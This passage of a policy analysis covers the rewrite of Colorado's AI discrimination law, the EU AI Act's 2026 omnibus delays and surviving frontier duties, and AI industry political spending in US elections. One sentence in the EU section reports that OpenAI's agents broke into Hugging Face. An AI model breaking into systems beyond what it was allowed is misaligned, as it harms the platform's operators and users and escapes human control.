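| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
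| Developer's information | For deployers, the public and the attorney general | For deployers only: uses, training data, limits, instructions and updates |
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after modifications | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
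| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |
| Chance to fix a violation | Defence for companies that followed a recognised framework and fixed the problem | 60 days where the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, until 2030 |
| Liability between developer and deployer | Not settled | Divided by fault in discrimination cases, with limits on contracts that shift it |
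| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The Denver company would no longer have to do yearly paperwork, but it would still have most of its duties to applicants. If it scored 400 applications for one job and rejected 399, it would owe 399 people an explanation under the new law, much as under the old one. The law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) warns companies that expected relief that some of the remaining obligations are more closely tied to individual decisions and "may be harder to operationalize".

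SB 26-189 removed the requirement that companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the new law, a company could use a biased tool for years without testing it, as long as it told applicants about the tool and explained its rejections. Ordinary discrimination law still gives the company some reason to test, and SB 26-189 strengthens that reason by voiding contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. Those terms are not voided when the tool is used in ways the developer never intended.

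Some of the changes simply improve the drafting. The new law lets lenders use a notice required by federal credit law if it contains the necessary information, and lets schools use their existing procedures for student records. It also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for making decisions about people and its usage policy forbids that use. These provisions spare companies duplicate work while doing little to weaken the law's protections.

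### Claims about cost and claims about harm

Both sides were more confident about the old law's costs than their evidence allowed. Justice Department lawyers, who were trying to have the law struck down, wrote in their complaint that its requirements would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups" (quoted in Prentzel, 2026, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI*). That claim leaves out the exemption from the heaviest duties for employers with fewer than 50 staff. It is more accurate for start-ups that sold hiring tools, because the exemption did not cover developers.

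The replacement has no exemption for small businesses, as Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026) points out. The law's only allowance for company size is the "commercially reasonable" limit on human review. A company with 30 employees therefore gained much less from the repeal than one with 300, even though opponents of the original act had emphasized its burden on small firms.

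Official figures covered only the state's own costs, not what companies will spend. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement SB 26-189 in its first budget year, assuming that the work, including writing the rules and the first six months of enforcement, would take two fifths of one employee's time. The sum shows that legislators expected little enforcement at first.

The department also did not estimate those costs when it wrote the rules. Crenshaw (2026) complained about this in October in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents the businesses that must comply. The complaint is reasonable whatever the Chamber's motives, because nobody can weigh a rule's costs without an estimate. State law does let anyone request a cost-benefit analysis within five days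 of a proposed rule's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

Supporters thought opponents were ignoring the harm of doing nothing. Rodriguez argued in 2024 that biased systems could easily lead to discrimination in housing and hiring. When the court order delayed enforcement again, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, objected that people would remain exposed to the "real and documented harms" of AI in decisions about their lives. Consumer Reports emphasised that people would benefit in practice from being able to see why a system had rejected them and correct mistakes in their data.

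The argument that opponents overstated the costs is strongest for companies that bought AI tools from others. Vendors had to supply documents for the impact assessment, private citizens could not sue under the law, and following its checklist gave a company a good defence. But supporters had no measured costs to cite, because the law never took effect. The repeated delays also imposed costs on careful companies, which had prepared risk programmes and assessments that the state then stopped requiring.

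### Which pressures a better draft would have avoided

A clearer law could have prevented the dispute over liability. Developers feared paying for what their customers did with a tool, and deployers feared paying for defects they could not see. SB 26-189 divides fault according to what each party did and makes developers liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to. Legislators could have written this rule in 2024, and doing so might have allowed a proper rewrite in August 2025. The original draft also required repeated impact assessments, a flaw that gave employers a concrete burden to complain about.

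Lobbying would have continued under almost any version of the law. Business groups were still pressing for changes to the rules in October 2026, after legislators had removed the duties those groups disliked most, but their requests had become more modest. Crenshaw welcomed several revisions and asked for twelve more months and narrower definitions. The better law may have softened the opposition, or the groups may have asked for less only because the attorney general, who was writing the rules, could not repeal the statute.

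The budget shortfall was unrelated to AI and would have brought legislators back in August 2025 anyway. Concern about the law's cost to government arose partly because the law covered government agencies. The Department of Law now considers state and local governments exempt from SB 26-189, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A similar exemption in 2024 would have removed one reason for delay, but it would have weakened protections for people whose benefits depend on a government's software.

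The lawsuit was only partly a response to the draft. Legislators could have removed the Justice Department's main argument by leaving out the diversity clause, and they could have excluded general chatbots more clearly. But xAI also sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a much narrower law, a ban on AI that produces realistic nude images from ordinary photographs. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a court refused to block that law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and the company appealed. The Justice Department supported xAI in that case too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

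The Trump administration wanted a single national policy, and its December 2025 executive order had set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, so Colorado would probably have faced federal pressure in some form. But by the time xAI and the department went to court, Polis had been asking for changes for almost two years and legislators had already postponed the law once, so the case added urgency to a rewrite that was already under way.

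If Colorado had passed a text like SB 26-189 in 2024, it might well have had a working law by February 2026. Its experience is the best evidence so far that bad drafting can lead a state to lose its own rule, or at least to delay it by eleven months and drop the more demanding half.

### The new rules and the old lawsuit

SB 26-189 left important questions to the attorney general, especially the question of when a tool "materially influences" a decision. His office proposed rules on 11 August 2026, revised them on 6 October after more than 60 comments, and held a public hearing on 26 October. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes a dispute over cases in which a person and a tool independently reach the same conclusion. Some speakers wanted the law to apply only if the person had relied on the tool, while others supported the draft's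 presumption that certain outputs had influenced the decision.

The office adopted the rules on 19 November and kept a presumption of this kind. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, if a tool ranks or scores an applicant and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the state presumes that the result mattered to the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence of how the person actually decided. Employers therefore cannot easily escape the law by adding a recruiter who approves whatever the software recommends. The presumption also brings back some of the paperwork that legislators had removed, because an employer that wants to rebut it will have to record how its recruiters work.

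The adoption of the rules also restarted the lawsuit's timetable. xAI has 28 days from adoption to seek an injunction against the new law, so its deadline would be 17 December 2026 if the period began on 19 November. Weiser cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that xAI may not file. The company now has less to challenge, since the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity clause are gone and Grok could qualify for the exclusion for general chatbots. The law still takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies may have to follow it before anyone can penalise them.

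### Other states and other kinds of AI law

Several states considered laws like Colorado's and backed away, but not all of them were reacting to Colorado's experience. Connecticut's Senate passed a similar bill in April 2024, but it died in the House in early May after Governor Ned Lamont opposed it, before Polis had signed SB 24-205. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a comparable bill in March 2025 as a burden on business. Texas began with a broad draft and in June 2025 enacted a much narrower law, which mainly forbids private companies from using AI with intent to discriminate or cause certain other harms.

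All of this happened before Colorado first postponed its law in August 2025. Polis's public doubts may have encouraged Youngkin and the Texas legislators, but they cannot explain what happened in Connecticut in 2024. Most of the pattern probably arose because the same industries disliked the same design in each state. Others did refer to Colorado's experience, though. For example, the handout for the New Mexico Legislature included a section of critiques alongside its summary of the law.

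Rules on high-risk uses of AI also survived elsewhere, usually in a narrower form. California, Connecticut and Illinois have adopted measures on automated employment decisions, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law start on the same day as SB 26-189. Colorado's legislators also kept regulating AI. In the session in which they replaced SB 24-205, they passed a chatbot safety law that requires protections for minors and procedures for users at risk of suicide.

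Frontier safety rules show even less sign of damage, and states were strengthening them while Colorado weakened its rule on AI use. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Colorado's postponement, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. In July 2026, two months after Colorado's repeal, Illinois enacted SB 315. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and, from 2028, undergo annual independent audits, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026). California's proposed audit requirement had failed with SB 1047.

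Spillover is easier to see in Washington. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. The administration had its own reasons for wanting a national standard, so Colorado's ban may have been more an example than a cause. But federal limits could also affect state laws unlike Colorado's. A draft federal bill made public in June 2026 would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models, according to *The Machine Learning Curve* (Sheppard, 2026). That wording threatens frontier safety rules such as SB 53 more than it threatens a law about how employers use a hiring tool.

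## How concern about competitiveness weakened the EU AI Act and the laws around it

Colorado's legislators borrowed much of their idea of "high-risk" AI from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. In both places, legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems before anyone had to follow them. But the EU's Act also covers frontier models, so it is a direct test of whether opposition to a rule on high-risk uses spread to a frontier safety rule in the same law.

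### Two sets of duties in one law

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists examples of high-risk AI, including software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores borrowers, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Some are stand-alone systems, and others are part of products that already need safety checks under other EU laws.

A company that sells CV-sorting software would have to manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible. It would also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. Employers using the software would have fewer duties, which avoids much of the duplicated work in Colorado's original design.

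The Act states these requirements broadly. European standards bodies were supposed to supply the details in harmonised standards, which are technical documents that explain how to comply. Regulators would presume that a company following these standards had met the requirements.

The other set of duties applies to developers of general-purpose models, who must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A stricter tier, the EU's frontier safety rule, covers models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk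 if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

### Draghi's report

In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi published *The future of European competitiveness*. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote the report at the request of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. AI regulation was a small part of the economic problems he described. He wrote that Europe invested too little in research, lacked skilled workers and had let American companies take the lead in new technologies. Electricity in Europe can also cost two to three times as much as in the United States (Fortune, 2026).

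In writing, Draghi praised the ambitions of the AI Act and GDPR but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. He was blunter when speaking about the two laws. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted him as saying "we are killing our companies".

The high-risk duties were still two years away, so they could not yet have put any company out of business. But GDPR had applied since 2018, and Draghi treated it and the AI Act as parts of one problem. That is some evidence of spillover, since experience with the privacy law seems to have shaped expectations of the AI law. Amodei had made a similar point about people who had seen European regulation.

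Draghi also objected to the amount of regulation. According to Lawfare, he counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators. A company that objects to the number of laws will object to a new one even if it is well written. Draghi recommended studying how digital laws affect small companies, with the aim of exempting them from rules that only large ones can meet. Such exemptions would have made little difference to frontier developers, most of which are large.

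In January 2025 the European Commission published a plan called the competitiveness compass. The Commission's *High-level conference on competitiveness* states that Draghi's report directly inspired 90 per cent of the plan's flagship initiatives. Researchers at the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also cite his call for simpler rules in their account of the EU's digital policy.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

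The clearest loss was the AI Liability Directive, a companion to the Act that the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to help people seek compensation for harm from AI. Someone who sues over a faulty system usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult without seeing how the system works. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* explains that the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm.

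On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) described the news as a surprise. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the decision a "strategic mistake", Kroet (2025) reported. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October.

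Industry pressure probably contributed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that technology companies had been pushing for simpler rules. American pressure may have contributed too, since US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris on the day of the announcement. But his speech can't have prompted the decision, because the Commission was dropping 37 proposals at once and would have needed more than a day to draw up that list.

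Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concludes that the proposed AI liability directive's prospects already looked poor before the Paris summit. The European Parliament's record of the proposal's progress, *AI liability directive*, shows that the Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary and wanted the committee in charge to propose rejecting it. Poland, which chaired meetings of the national governments in early 2025, was still interested in continuing, however.

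Legislators who thought the proposal unnecessary had a reasonable argument. In October 2024 the EU had adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and lets courts order disclosure and presume causation in some cases. That directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not harms such as being refused a loan by a biased system. Withdrawing the proposal therefore left a gap, though a smaller one than the proposal's scope suggests.

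Bad experience with the AI Act is unlikely to explain the withdrawal of the liability proposal, because only the Act's bans and a few general provisions had applied when the Commission announced it, and only for nine days. The Act may have hurt the proposal in a milder way, by persuading legislators that they had already done enough about AI. Wlezien's thermostat model would predict that effect even without a backlash.

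### The campaign to stop the clock

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" on the Act. Of these four companies, only Mistral is mainly an AI developer. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) reports that the executives wanted time to comply and further simplification of the rules. Some national leaders also wanted a pause, including Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who had asked for one in June.

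The EU also faced pressure from the American government. Donald Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory.

More than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the European Consumer Organisation, opposed any delay or reopening of the Act. They argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) had warned that the turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a rule-maker. That credibility also mattered outside Europe, since Colorado had borrowed heavily from the EU's rules.

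Draghi, Europe's best-known critic of overregulation, supported a pause in September 2025, but only for the high-risk duties. He said the bans had "landed without major complications" and that codes of practice and Commission guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities. He was therefore content, at least in public, to leave the rules for frontier models in place.

### What legislators changed in 2026

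On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to amend the Act. BDO Malta's *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk AI would have applied only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready. Companies would then have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve months for AI in products. If the guidance never came, the duties would still have applied by December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that this was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

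The Parliament wanted fixed dates and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. The national governments agreed to them. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they ruled out an earlier start if the standards were ready sooner. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

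| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the Act's high-risk duties | Under machinery law, with matching requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
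| Simplified quality management | For the smallest companies | For most small and medium-sized companies |
| Systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk duties | Must register | Must register, with less information |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date, but 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
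| General-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Stand-alone systems got 16 more months to comply and AI in products got 12, both less than the companies had asked for. Some effects will outlast the delay, because a system escapes the high-risk duties if its maker puts it on the market before they begin and does not significantly change its design. The maker of a hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore keep selling new copies for years without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

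Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission can reduce the Act's requirements where another product law already gives equal protection.

Legislators kept a weaker version of the duty on staff knowledge, and this change owes more to experience than the others do. The original duty had applied since February 2025 to every organisation that provided AI or used it professionally, which could include a bakery that wrote its newsletter with a chatbot. It was overbroad, and companies, especially small ones, had complained about the burden.

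They also rejected some of the Commission's cuts. Loyens & Loeff's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) notes that they restored the registration duty for systems that providers considered exempt. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias.

The changes satisfied critics on neither side. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is largely right about the requirements, most of which remain. But the delay has a real effect on anyone a biased hiring tool rejects before December 2027, as civil society groups argued. The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the omnibus for a broad pause in AI regulation.

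### What the high-risk duties might cost

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021 and concern the Commission's first draft. In its impact assessment, the Commission expected the provider of a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, estimated that it could cost a small company up to €400,000 and would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

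Most of the gap between the two figures for a single company comes from the quality management system. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. The highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance comes to roughly €400,000. A manufacturer of medical devices already has such a system and would only need to extend it, while a start-up selling its first hiring tool probably has none. Both figures could be about right for different companies. Legislators reduced what was probably a start-up's largest cost by letting more small companies use a simplified system.

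Any total for the whole economy also depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission assumed 5 to 15 per cent. When the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, checked 106 business systems against the draft in 2023, it classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 per cent. The true share in that sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The sample may not be typical of European companies, but the result supports Draghi's later complaint that the Act was "a source of uncertainty". A company that can't tell whether a rule applies to it may have to pay lawyers to find out, even if the rule turns out not to apply.

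Nobody has measured the cost of complying with the high-risk duties, because those duties have not yet applied. Legislators wrote in the omnibus that the burden had been "heavier than expected", but they gave no figure and blamed late standards and slow national governments.

### Late standards as the simpler explanation

Practical problems may be enough to explain the delay, without any concern about competitiveness. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, and they were still not ready when the omnibus passed. In September 2025 it was also unclear in most member states which authority would supervise companies. If the duties had begun in August 2026, the maker of a hiring tool would have had to guess how accurate the tool had to be, and in some countries it might have had no authority to ask. Even a strong supporter of the Act could have accepted a delay for these reasons.

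Late standards explain the Commission's original proposal well. It would have started companies' duties six months after the guidance was ready, which the Commission would have had little reason to propose if it mainly wanted to spare companies those duties. But late standards cannot explain why legislators moved machinery to another law, narrowed the definition of a safety component or gave more companies lighter paperwork. Worry about competitiveness would explain those changes. Still, the legislators were less hostile to regulation than companies or civil society groups might have supposed. They also added two bans and allowed the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, to enter and seal company premises when it investigates certain AI systems.

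The standards were late partly because of a flaw in the Act itself. Legislators had fixed a starting date but left the standards to outside committees they did not control. Opponents therefore had a true and simple complaint that did not depend on whether the duties were worthwhile. An unrealistic timetable was enough to force a public retreat, although the backlash argument is usually about rules that demand the wrong things.

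### Why the frontier duties survived

The omnibus did not change the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the stricter ones for models with systemic risk. The only related change concerns codes of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU by formally approving it, but developers may still rely on a code that it considers adequate.

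As Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 gives the state far weaker powers.

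The Commission has help with this work from a panel of 60 independent experts, a complaints tool and a whistleblower channel. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff. The omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to be set in the ordinary budget, so the Commission may have trouble using its powers against several large developers at once.

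The enforcement powers took effect days after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legislators had signed the omnibus on 8 July, before the attack, so the attack cannot explain why the duties survived. Most frontier developers are American, so one might have expected American pressure to weaken these duties most. Google and others had asked for more time to comply with the code of practice, partly because the Commission's guidance was late.

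A likelier reason is that the frontier duties cost most European companies nothing directly. Siemens and Philips had far more to lose from the rules for AI in products. The frontier duties had also applied for almost a year by the time the omnibus passed, and most major developers had signed the code, though Meta refused. Developers that had already done the work to comply had less to gain from repeal. The code also gave them detailed instructions, so they could not complain, as makers of high-risk systems could, that standards were missing.

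This limits how far the European case supports the backlash argument. If opposition to one kind of AI rule spread easily to others, it should have reached the frontier duties in 2026. The frontier duties were in the same law as the unpopular high-risk duties. Legislators were already amending that law under pressure from companies and a foreign government, and they could have delayed the frontier duties by adding one more clause.

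The liability proposal failed and the frontier duties survived partly because the duties were already law. Passing the proposal or removing the duties would have required agreement from a majority in the Parliament and enough national governments, so reluctance to regulate could block the proposal without undoing the duties. If the EU had waited until 2026 to consider the duties, after Draghi's report, it might well have refused to adopt them.

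## How AI companies and investors organised against regulation

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Meta separately opposed one bill, SB 1047, in 2024. By the end of 2025, Andreessen Horowitz's two founders, OpenAI's president and his wife, and Meta had together put about $115 million into political committees that could keep fighting AI laws over many elections. The cereal and toy makers of the 1970s, by contrast, had raised their $16 million to stop a single FTC proceeding. Lasting committees are closer to what Amodei feared, because they can oppose good rules later as easily as clumsy ones now.

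### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest of the new groups, is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, and Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing with the Federal Election Commission for August to December 2025, lists very few. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August, half of it attributed to Marc Andreessen and half to Benjamin Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

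Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on the commission's records. This brought the committee's total to $75.1 million, almost all of it from three households. News reports often used a larger figure, such as the $125 million in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The difference may be pledges, or gifts to an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

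Leading the Future gave $5 million each to two other super PACs, NOTUS reported. Think Big spends on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones. Leading the Future's founders copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake had spent more than $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a prominent critic of the industry, which was meant to warn other critics.

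The group's leaders say they want one national law. Zac Moffatt, who helps to run it, said in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that the group supports candidates who "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Build American AI has the same aim and that AI leaders worried individual states would overregulate.

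### Meta's committees

Meta concentrated on the states. In September 2025 it gave $45 million to a committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, and that year it gave $20 million to another that works only in California. These figures come from tax and state filings described in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026). The committees started while Meta was complaining that California's legislators were advancing burdensome technology bills. But Meta gave SB 53 guarded praise after Newsom signed it that September, so the company was probably worried about more than that bill.

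In early 2026 Meta added one committee for Republicans and one for Democrats and began spending in Texas and Illinois. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* attributes the campaign to concern about a patchwork of state rules, and points out that $65 million is a large sum for state races, which are cheap. In Illinois the money went into at least four legislative races. That July, Illinois still enacted SB 315, which includes an audit requirement.

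### The money on the other side

A rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future. Its leaders are former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) calls Public First Action a super PAC, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's money went to a nonprofit in the network and that the company ruled out using it on elections. The gift may still have helped the network's candidates by paying for other work and leaving more of the unrestricted donations for campaigns. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

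By September, Public First Action had raised $80 million. Scripps News reported that half of it had come from Anthropic, twice the company's February gift.

| Network | Main known donors | Money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $75.1 million raised by the lead committee, at least $54 million spent by the network | One national framework |
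| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million contributed | AI-friendly candidates in state elections |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and others | $80 million raised by Public First Action, more than $63 million spent by the network | Stricter oversight of AI |

The spending figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit, and Public First's figure is its own count. By these figures, the network that wanted more regulation slightly outspent Leading the Future, and opponents of state rules spent more in total only when Meta's state committees are included. Patashnik's argument that scattered beneficiaries rarely defend a law would lead us to expect a larger gap in the opponents' favour, but an AI company and its allies supplied much of the pro-regulation network's money.

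Anthropic has its own interests. In 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of exaggerating dangers so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and eventually spent $8.2 million against him through Think Big. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, the group's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, for taking donations from Palantir employees, and for receiving support from rival super PACs. None of these attacks concerned the RAISE Act, apparently because the group did not expect Democratic voters to punish a candidate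 for regulating AI. The focus on Palantir was also odd, since NOTUS reports that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is one of Leading the Future's main donors.

Groups that favoured AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to help Bores:

- Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, spent more than $13 million.
- You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million.
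- DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people connected with the AI safety movement, spent $2.5 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, on 23 June 2026. With most of the votes counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores had 35 per cent.

The $8.2 million spent against Bores, a politician who had regulated AI, may not have caused his defeat, because Lasher had been the favourite from the start. Lasher had the support of Governor Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million backing him. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 per cent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race, and 31 per cent on the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind, and by May the gap was four points or less in every poll.

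The attacks may even have helped Bores. In February he told CNN that constituents had first heard of him through the super PAC's text messages, according to Common Dreams' *Meta Drops $65 Million on Super PACs to Back Pro-AI Candidates*. He had an incentive to say this, but the odds and the polls did move in his favour. Much of the money supporting him also arrived because Leading the Future had made him a target. But he lost despite that money, so the race is poor evidence that voters reward a politician for putting AI safety first.

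The industry also gained no ally in Lasher, who disowned both networks in his victory speech and said he would not take his cues from either company. He had already promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, which goes well beyond anything in the RAISE Act.

Leading the Future also lost some donors because of the campaign. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to what had happened to Bores. In October Ron Conway, an investor who had given Think Big $500,000, said he would not donate again. The group's most aggressive act had provoked a backlash, much as Congress's attempt to restrict the FTC did in 1980.

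### Did badly designed laws cause the mobilisation?

By November 2026, three people who had led the passage of major state AI laws had run for Congress. If companies had organised because the laws were faulty, they would probably have attacked the sponsors of broad laws and spared the sponsors of narrow ones.

| Candidate | State law | Who must comply | Leading the Future's spending against the candidate | Result in 2026 |
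|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | $8.2 million | Lost the primary |
| Scott Wiener | SB 53, California | Mainly large frontier developers | None recorded | Elected |
| Manny Rutinel | SB 24-205, Colorado | Developers of high-risk AI, employers, lenders, landlords and others (before its repeal) | None recorded | Elected |

This is nearly the opposite of what the design explanation predicts. Colorado's law was the broadest of the three and had the clearest drafting faults, but the group did not target Rutinel. It spent its money against Bores, who sponsored a law that binds a few rich companies. In Citation Needed's figures, Bores accounts for all of the network's spending against candidates. A spending map from Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes the group, adds only $40,000 against Briscoe Cain, a candidate in Texas.

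Narrowing the RAISE Act did not protect Bores either. In April 2026, after New York had cut it back to something close to SB 53, the group was still promising to spend millions to keep him out of Congress. The group may have been reacting to his platform rather than his law, since he was also running on compulsory independent testing of frontier models and, from April, a tax on AI. But these were proposals for federal policy, and the group says AI rules should be federal.

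Three candidates are too few to support a firm conclusion, and tactics may explain whom the group attacked. Bores looked easy to beat in November 2025, and after the primary the group had good reason not to attack another sponsor.

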